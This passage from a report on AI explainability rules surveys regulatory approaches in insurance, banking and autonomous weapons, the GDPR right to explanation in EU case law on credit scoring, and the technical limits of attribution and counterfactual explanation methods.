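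The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) is more flexible. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors to require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully. An insurer could do this by using only simple models, or by allowing complex models only if they are accompanied by tools such as Shapley values or LIME. These tools estimate how much each input influenced an output, though the IAIS warns that both have flaws. The paper presents this condition as an option, so an insurer that chose another method would not be breaking a rule.

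The IAIS also accepts that some models are too complex to explain as well as it would like. In those cases, it suggests that insurers consider safeguards such as human oversight, or a simpler model if the risks are high.

The paper's sample explanations suggest that the standard could be quite low. In one, a driver learns that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium, but not whether it raised or lowered the price. In another, a customer learns that the timing and nature of a claim "matched patterns requiring additional verification", which gives the customer almost nothing to dispute. The IAIS suggests that a chatbot could state that it is 85% confident and offer to connect the customer to a person, which may be useful but does not explain the answer.

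In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to relax the requirement in some cases. They note that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor may conclude only that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". They also find it ironic that regulators tend to class opaque models as riskier, then apply their demands for understanding most strictly to the models least able to meet them.

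One proposal would allow waivers for bank models that fall only slightly short of the explanation standard and perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to compensate by testing whether the model gives stable results, monitoring it continuously and installing circuit breakers that stop it in extreme conditions. If the model could seriously affect customers or the bank's safety, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using it as soon as someone found a serious flaw.

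The argument for waivers is that a ban could prevent banks from using better tools to manage risk. This is reasonable if the bank can measure performance well. But granting a waiver requires evidence of how the model behaves under unusual conditions, and a bank may have very little data from past crises. Circuit breakers help only if someone has foreseen what should trigger them.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter limit on how far an opaque model can lower the capital a bank must hold. Suppose the standard method would require a bank to hold £100 million, but its own model gives £60 million. In simplified terms, the current international rules set a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must hold at least £72.5 million. A regulator could raise the floor for an opaque model to, say, 85%. The bank could still use the model but would have to hold £85 million, so it would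 gain less from using the model and have more money to absorb losses if the model proved wrong.

American regulators have since loosened their guidance. In April 2026, three agencies replaced the main document, from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess a model's design, with comparison against other models as an alternative. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

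One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its handbook on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook as an example of how to set a standard, because it called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including the kinds that the guidance leaves out. US lenders still have a separate duty to give reasons when they refuse credit. By contrast, Canada's model-risk rules for banks and insurers take effect in May 2027.

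### Weapons whose effects nobody can explain

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on those that target people, and limits on the rest.

The ICRC's test is about a weapon's effects, such as what it will hit, where and when. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A commander who does not know what might trigger an attack cannot do either. A clinician can read the reasons for a recommendation and then reject it, but an explanation given after a weapon has struck can help only investigators and the courts, so the commander needs to understand the weapon before launching it.

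For weapons, prediction probably matters more than explanation. Extensive tests might show that a weapon attacks only a certain type of missile, even if nobody can follow its calculations. But an enemy may create conditions that the testers never tried, and a commander who knows what the weapon responds to is more likely to foresee how it might fail.

States have not agreed to this ban. On 21 November 2026, after five days of UN talks, the 128 participating countries decided to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel, secured a weaker agreement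 that leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The drafters could adopt the ICRC's test, weaken it or leave it out.

### Has any of these rules stopped a system?

There is no well-known case of any of these rules keeping a particular system out of use. The European duties have not taken effect, and the weapons ban is only a proposal. Evidence for the others would be hard to find, because organisations rarely announce that they have dropped a system before launch, and supervisors usually keep their discussions with banks private. The French ruling is the most likely to have kept a system out of use, because a public body's lawyers can tell it in advance that a model that revises itself may not decide alone.

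| Rule or proposal | Who must explain or understand the system | What happens if they cannot | Has it stopped a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling, 2018 | The public body must explain the decision to the person affected | The algorithm may not decide alone | No known case |
| Canadian directive, 2019 | The federal department must explain the decision to the person affected | The department breaks government policy | No known case |
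| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer must help the organisation using the system to interpret its output | The developer may not sell the system | No, the duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US medical software exemption | The developer must let clinicians review the basis for recommendations | The FDA regulates the software as a device | No known case, and the FDA may still allow its sale |
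| UAE bank standards, 2022 | The bank must fully understand an outside company's model | The bank must treat the model as unfit for purpose | No known case |
| IAIS paper, 2025 | The insurer should explain outcomes to customers and supervisors | The insurer should consider safeguards or a simpler model | No known case, and the paper is only advice |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Banks may use interpretability measures to check a model | Regulators will not criticise the bank for that alone | No, it contains no bar |
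| ICRC proposal, 2021 | The weapon's users must understand, predict and explain its effects | States would ban the weapon | No, it is not law |

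## What must people be told after an automated decision, and does that stop bad systems?

Few laws make explanation a condition of using an automated system. Far more require the organisation to explain a decision afterwards to the person affected. The best known of these is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether it contained a right to explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does, but several people who have tried to use the right spent years in dispute before anyone told them much.

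### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Europe's data protection authorities treat the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. In the authorities' view, it still covers a decision when an employee rubber-stamps every score.

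Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes decisions of this kind about them. If it does, they can get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Recital 71 adds that people should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but are not binding on their own.

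The recital is the only one of these passages that uses the word "explanation". In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore created no right to have a particular decision explained. They noted that the legislators could have included such a right in Article 22's list of safeguards but did not. They also argued that "the logic involved" could hardly refer to the reasons for one decision, because the phrase also appears in the articles on privacy notices, which organisations must usually provide before they decide anything. On this reading, people have only a right to know that a system exists and roughly how it works.

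Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports that they also suggested that an organisation cannot legally deploy a system under the GDPR if the system cannot provide this information. A right to explanation would then also be a condition of deployment.

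The two readings hardly differ for the invented lender's formula, because anyone who knows the formula and their own data can work out why they scored 38. Once the lender switches to a neural network, a general description of the system no longer explains why it refused a particular person, so whether that person learns anything useful depends on which reading applies.

### The score can be the decision

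The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who owes the explanation. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. Blasek (2025) describes how a refused borrower used to be unable to get an explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. The bank had not calculated the score and could not explain it. SCHUFA could reply that it had made no decision, and offer general information about its scoring.

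In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a bank "draws strongly" on that score. The agency must therefore meet the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR and explain the score to the person if they ask.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) gives the fullest account of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

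CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which told the agency to explain. The agency went to court, claiming the details were a trade secret. It lost in 2019, and the judgment became final. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined to do so. It thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had given CK nothing new since the judgment.

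The agency's account was also hard to believe. It said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that lost her the contract had reached the opposite result.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into the score
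- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true

The CJEU agreed that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and in a form she can understand. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that she must be able to tell which of her data the agency used and how. An organisation must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

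But the court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough of an explanation on its own because most people could not follow it. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data.

This could help the invented loan applicant, who has an income of 36,000 and one missed payment. The lender's letter could say that an income of 60,000 would have been enough for a loan, and that without the missed payment the score would still have been too low, at 48. The applicant whose income the clerk mistyped would get the same letter and see at once that something was wrong. Neither would learn why the lender deducts 10 points for a missed payment, or whether it should.

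The CJEU ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to release. The CJEU also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

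### What Austrian and German authorities then ordered

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. Orders in other people's cases show what the ruling means in practice.

On 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies to tell it what the ruling required.

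In May, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ordered a credit agency to give a man a proper explanation within four weeks. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that he had complained in December 2018, almost six and a half years earlier. The agency had denied making automated decisions about him. The case revealed that it had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but it never identified which information was secret or submitted it to the court for review, despite repeated requests.

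According to an earlier order in the same case, Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), the agency said that income, payment behaviour and line of work counted most in its method, and that it assumed young people were more likely to default. It called anything more detailed a trade secret.

The strictest order concerned an energy contract. In October 2023, a man applied to an Austrian energy supplier through an agent. Within about a minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier handled up to 10,000 applications a month and relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) gave the supplier and KSV1870 four weeks to explain the decision in terms an average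 person could understand. They had to disclose which of his data went into the score, the statistical principles behind the calculation, and how each item affected the result.

The authority also immediately barred KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions of this kind unless he consented. The order therefore contained both a duty to explain and a bar on use. The bar was imposed because KSV1870 had broken Article 22 by calculating and passing on the score, and it did not depend on the quality of the explanation. It covered only the man who had complained, so KSV1870 could go on scoring everybody else.

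German courts have reached different conclusions. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held in April that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how they affected it and how much weight they carried. General information about the method was not enough, and trade secrecy was no defence. The court also accepted that people may claim damages if opaque scoring leaves them feeling powerless.

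Appeal courts have focused more on whether an automated decision took place. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the judges said the mere possibility that the score influenced someone was not enough. OLG München, in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), refused to stop an agency's scoring when the claimant had not identified a decision that depended on it.

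Austria's highest administrative court takes the same view. A mail-order company looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information. The authority and a lower court both sided with him. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned the lower court's ruling because that court had never established that anyone made a specific automated decision about him, or how it affected him.

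The legal reasoning is sound, since the GDPR ties the right to decisions covered by Article 22. But it places a heavy burden on the person affected. A customer who is allowed to pay only in advance may not know that a company looked up a score, let alone that the score determined the payment terms. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people often do not know an AI system is being used in a way that affects them.

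### Other duties to explain

Newer European laws are meant to make the right easier to claim. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) credits the scholar Łukasz Górski with pointing out that this threshold is much lower than "solely" automated. A bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and can have a person review both the assessment and the decision.

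Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Anyone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right will probably matter little until the Act's main duties for those systems begin in December 2027. An organisation might satisfy it without saying much about the model. For example, a bank would have described both the system's role and the main element of the decision if it explained that the credit score counted most and that the applicant's income was too low.

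Outside the EU, the duties vary from a statement of specific reasons to a paragraph in a privacy policy.

| Law | Applies from | Which decisions | What people can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | May 2018 | Solely automated, with serious effects | How the organisation used their data to reach the result |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The logic and risks of the assessment, and its effect on the decision |
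| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Tied to the Act's high-risk rules | Adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with a right to contest it |
| US credit law | 1970s | Refusals of credit, by people or machines | The specific main reasons |
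| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Consequential decisions that use automated systems | Details that regulators are still settling |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions with little or no human involvement | Notice before use, then the logic and the outcome on request |
| Australian Privacy Act | 10 December 2026 | Significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially supports | A general description in the organisation's privacy policy |

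The main change in Britain's 2025 Act was to permit more automated decisions. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

The American duty to explain credit refusals is much older than machine learning. A lender must either state the main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, and it may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty covers every refusal, so applicants do not need to prove that a computer made the decision, a point that caused difficulty for the German and Austrian claims.

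However, the official commentary on the rule lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own system is no defence. This came very close to the Lords committee's bar on use, although it relied entirely on a duty to individual applicants. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the duty did not change, so a lender whose model cannot produce accurate reasons still risks breaking the law.

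Colorado's regulators must decide what counts as a reason. In an October 2026 comment on the state's draft rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who is told that the employer considered "employment information". This gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer instead says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record or argue that other work should count. Thornhill also wants employers to separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it, a distinction similar to that between an explanation and a justification.

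Australia's disclosure duty will help individuals least. Privacy policies must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, but a person who receives an unfavourable decision gets no explanation of it.

### How organisations respond when people ask

Few studies have examined compliance systematically. In one, published in 2022, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The replies had omissions and other shortcomings. Companies also understood the duty differently, which the researchers thought might be partly due to differences between the language versions of the GDPR. The study came before the CJEU's rulings, so companies may do better now.

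The court cases are a biased sample, because people who receive a good explanation rarely sue. But they do show what a company can tell people for years without being stopped. One Austrian agency told a customer that her credit was very good after its assessment had led to her being turned down. Another denied making automated decisions. The energy supplier mainly referred its rejected customer to the credit agency's information, and the agency stated in its privacy notice that the business partner alone made the judgment.

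Evidence of what people do with explanations is scarcer still. In the energy case, the supplier offered the man a contract on different terms in January 2024, almost three months after refusing him, but by then he had signed a worse deal with a competitor. In February, he told KSV1870 that he would go to court to have any wrong or incomplete data corrected. The agency treated this as a request for correction, checked his score by hand and improved it. He never received an adequate explanation, and the better score, which he apparently got by threatening to sue, came too late to save him money. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that a right to have a person review the decision may sometimes be more useful than an explanation of the model.

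Enforcement can also be slow when a large company resists. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role in Uber's automated decisions to cut drivers off from its app over suspected fraud, and ordered the company to explain those decisions. Uber did not satisfy the order, and that October a lower court put the penalty at 584,000 euros. Nannini cites the Dutch litigation as an example of how hard it is to enforce rights to data.

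Uber's 825 million euro fine, reported in 2026, is more than a thousand times larger. Rijo connects it to Article 22, which restricts decisions made by machines alone. On that account, regulators fined Uber for how it made decisions, and the fine is not evidence that they penalize poor explanations heavily. The two sums came from different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but a company reading about them would worry much more about whether it may automate a decision than about how well it explains one.

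### A "procedural sedative"

Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the CJEU has weakened the right to an explanation while appearing to strengthen it. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) warns that explanations can calm people without helping them contest decisions. The company writes the explanation and has an interest in not being held to account. The court has treated formulas and other technical details as too difficult for ordinary people, which removes the material an independent expert would need to check the company's explanation. Companies can also use the trade secret procedure to delay, because the authorities that must review the secrets are already overworked.

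The GDPR seems to require an accurate explanation, although Metikoš says it grants only a right to an explanation, not to an accurate one. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and it told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her. The court also said that disclosing a formula was not enough, but it did not forbid anyone to disclose one.

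The criticism is much stronger when it is about proof. CK could tell that her explanation was wrong because it said her credit was good, yet she had been turned down. But most false explanations will fit the decision. If a lender's neural network relied on a postcode but the letter cites a missed payment, the applicant has no reason to doubt the letter. The expert in Vienna had proposed, as a remedy, letting CK compare her score with other people's, but the CJEU did not require this. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, also question whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent.

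Consumer groups still consider the right to an explanation essential. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, describes an explanation as the minimum people need to notice mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. BEUC wants EU guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked and that link the right to explanation with the right to complain.

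BEUC is clearly right about mistakes in the data. The applicant with the mistyped income needs only an honest letter to spot the error, and a company has little reason to hide it. Unfair practices are harder to detect because they usually show up only across many people. A woman who learns that her income counted against her cannot tell from the letter whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same income. A regulator or consumer group would have to collect and compare many cases, and the letters might help with that.

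BEUC and Metikoš disagree less than the word "sedative" suggests. Metikoš wants to keep the right to an explanation and hopes courts will read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring interpretable models in some cases and giving outside critics as much access as possible. Under that reading, the duty to explain would also limit which systems organisations may use.

### Does the duty keep bad systems out of use?

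Selbst and Powles's idea that a system which cannot be explained cannot lawfully operate follows naturally from the CJEU's ruling. If complexity is no excuse and every affected person may demand an account of what the system did, an organisation that cannot provide one breaks the law each time somebody asks. In practice, the usual consequence is an order to explain within four weeks, perhaps with damages, and the system keeps running until someone asks for an explanation, wins their case and gets the order enforced.

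A company can also keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation. Whether that is enough depends on how closely courts examine the explanation. The Bayreuth court and the Austrian authority both want to know how each piece of data affected the score. A company with a simple points system can answer from its own formula, but one with a neural network has to rely on a tool that estimates the answer. A judge who read the word "actually" strictly could reject that estimate.

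This pressure appears to have some effect. In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, with points that people can add up themselves. Blasek lists the CJEU among the reasons for the agency's transparency initiative. If the rulings did contribute, they changed how Germans are scored more than any single explanation could have, by making an opaque model burdensome to defend. But credit scoring is a favourable case because it has a few dominant agencies, persistent litigants and a simple type of model that works tolerably well. A hospital or an online platform may have no such model to switch to.

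The duty to explain also puts pressure on systems that are hard to explain, which are not necessarily the bad ones. The Austrian agency that assumed young people were more likely to default could explain that assumption in a sentence. A young customer would then understand why their score was worse, but would have to turn to discrimination law or a competitor for help, because the duty does not require the agency to change the rule.

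## Can anyone measure whether an explanation is good?

A court doesn't need a general theory of explanation to decide whether one letter adequately explained why a borrower was refused a loan. An authority that approves systems before they are used has a harder job, because it needs a pass mark and a test that different inspectors would score the same way. Researchers have built many tests, but they measure different things, and the most exact ones leave out much of what a refused borrower wants to know.

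### Four qualities to measure

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, intelligible to its reader, useful for contesting the decision, or merely persuasive.

The invented lender could send several letters to the applicant who scored 38. A letter with the whole formula would be completely faithful, but many people would struggle to use it. A letter citing "a modest income and a missed payment" would be easier to read and still true, but it would not help the applicant with the mistyped income unless it also gave the figure on file. The vague letter about "financial resilience" might persuade more people than either of these.

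For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explainable system should do:

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
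4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with a reason that is wrong or unreadable. The "meaningful" principle corresponds to intelligibility, and "explanation accuracy" to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy because a system can correctly describe how it reached a bad decision, or incorrectly describe how it reached a good one. "Knowledge limits" covers when a system should decline to answer. For example, a program that identifies birds should decline when someone shows it an apple. None of the principles requires an explanation to help anyone contest a decision.

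Intelligibility is probably the easiest of these qualities to test. Researchers show people an explanation and ask them to predict the system's output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input did. The lender could show its letter to 400 people and ask what would happen if the applicant earned 60,000. More detail does not always help. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe, people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing everything overloaded them.

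In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), even legal experts who examined explanations from current tools, with European data protection law in mind, found them hard to understand and lacking in information.

### How much did each input count?

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A tool called SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

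The calculation needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50,000, has half a missed payment and scores 50. The refused applicant scored 12 points less. To divide up those 12 points, the lender starts with the average applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time. Changing the income to 36,000 lowers the score by 7 points, and changing the missed payments to one lowers it by another 5, so income is the main reason for the refusal.

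The lender could just as reasonably compare the applicant with somebody who earns 40,000 and has never missed a payment. That person also scores 50, but with this comparison the missed payment becomes the main reason.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Credit to income | Credit to missed payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000, half a missed payment | 50 | −7 | −5 | 38 |
| Income 40,000, no missed payments | 50 | −2 | −10 | 38 |

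Both rows correctly describe the same refusal by the same formula. A law that requires lenders to state the main reason, as American credit law does, therefore does not settle which reason that is unless it also specifies the baseline. There is no obvious choice of baseline, since average applicants, approved applicants and people exactly on the cut-off would all be defensible.

The order of the swaps makes no difference here, because the formula only adds its parts together. It would matter if the lender also took 6 points off anyone who had both an income below 40,000 and a missed payment, so that the applicant scored 32. The comparison is again with the person who earns 40,000 and has missed no payments. If the income changes first, the score falls by 2 points, and then by 16 when the missed payment is added. If the missed payment is added first, the score falls by 10, and then by 8 when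 the income changes. The Shapley value averages each factor's effect over the possible orders, which gives −5 for income and −13 for the missed payment.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula:

Credit for input j = sum over every S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without j, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs, each input has more than half a million such groups, so software usually estimates the answer.

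LIME, another popular tool, does not need a baseline. It generates many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation. LIME would find the true weights in the lender's formula, which are 0.5 points for each thousand of income and −10 points for each missed payment.

A neural network has no such weights to find, so LIME fits a straight line to what may be a curve. For example, a network's score might rise by one point per thousand of income up to 38,000 and then stop rising. If LIME generates hypothetical applicants who earn between 35,000 and 37,000, it estimates that each extra thousand adds a full point. If it spreads them evenly between 26,000 and 46,000, it estimates about 0.65 of a point. Each estimate is a fair summary of its range, but an applicant who relied on either would be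 wrong about the effect of a pay rise to 45,000.

### When methods disagree

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, for example about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed often settled such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argued in *Get Your Act Together* that this matters for regulation, because nobody can set a trustworthy standard for comparison without agreed measures of what matters in an explanation, and to whom.

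A saliency map colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the numbers that a network had learned, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything, and then drew the maps again. Several methods produced very different maps, as they should, but a few, including Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same ones. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned, which is a more serious flaw than inconsistency. They seem mostly to have traced edges in the picture.

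Adebayo's check can expose a bad method, but it can't prove that a method is good. A more direct test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If they mattered, the model's performance should fall sharply. But a picture with holes in it looks unlike anything the model saw in training, so performance may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the model without the removed pixels, but then they are testing a different model.

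*Feature salience* (2026) objects that a method can do well on removal tests and still fail at the job people want it for, such as detecting whether a model has learned a misleading shortcut. It argues that this job requires knowing how the inputs and the outcome are causally related in the world, which a feature attribution does not show.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes loan models that use age even though it does not predict default, because it helps them interpret other information that does. Suppose people tend to save a thousand a year, and those who have saved more than usual for their age repay more reliably. A 50-year-old with 60,000 and a 30-year-old with 40,000 are then equally good risks. A model that learns this will subtract something for age, and an attribution tool will report that age lowered the 50-year-old's score. That explanation is faithful to the model,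 but a reader would naturally conclude that older people default more, which is false. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) argues that popular methods systematically attribute importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome, and that their developers never defined precisely what question the methods should answer.

### Many true counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. The refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of 60,000, or with 40,000 and no missed payments. Anyone can put those numbers into the formula and get 50 both times.

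When several changes would each reverse a decision, it is hard to choose which one to give as the explanation. Software usually looks for the smallest, but there is no natural way to compare 20,000 of income with a missed payment. An applicant planning to try again would also want to know which change is possible, since they may find a better job but cannot undo last year's missed payment.

An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Kenji, a job applicant rejected by an employer's model. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change. He would also have got it if he were white. A company that sends only the smallest change will tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to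 rely on the counterfactual about race, whether or not it is the smallest change.

One counterfactual explanation will seldom both advise people on what to do next and reveal discrimination, because advice concerns things they can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot, such as race, sex or age. Checking each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination, since a model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, even if changing only their race or only their sex would not have altered the decision. Five characteristics with one alternative value each produce 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions instead. This seems better than sending a longer letter, although it assumes that people can guess what to ask.

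None of these calculations shows whether the lender's rule is fair or correct. They would describe a deduction of 100 points for a missed payment as accurately as a deduction of 10. Only repayment records could show whether 10 is the right number. Fairness is even harder to establish. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons fairly about different groups, even when nobody has tampered with the explanations. They argue that certifying this depends on assumptions about causes, which observing the model's behaviour cannot confirm.

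### Why a true explanation may not expose a wrong decision

Even so, an explanation might help somebody notice that a particular decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine mathematically what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense, generously assuming that common sense is right.

An applicant who earns 59,000 and has one missed payment scores 49.5, and the lender refuses them. A counterfactual shows that an income of 60,000 would have been enough. It seems absurd to treat two such similar people differently. If they should get the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. The mistake may be the approval of the imaginary applicant with 60,000.

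LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan raised the applicant's chance of approval, the opposite of what one would expect. Such a result would mean only that some of the model's probability estimates for similar people are inaccurate. If the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and the model estimates 40% when the truth is 50%, the refusal is still correct despite the wrong estimate. A third method, Anchors, finds a short rule that determines the decision for nearly all similar applicants. A conflict with that rule again shows only that the model decides wrongly for at least one similar applicant. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are not sufficient reason to reverse a decision.

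They identify other evidence that would be:

- The system used a wrong fact, and the correct one would change the result. A person could prove this if the organisation let them try different inputs, as when the applicant with the mistyped income enters 63,000 and gets 51.5.
- The system ignored a fact that should have settled the matter. A student accused of cheating might have dated drafts that show them writing the essay.
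- Equally good models disagree about the case.

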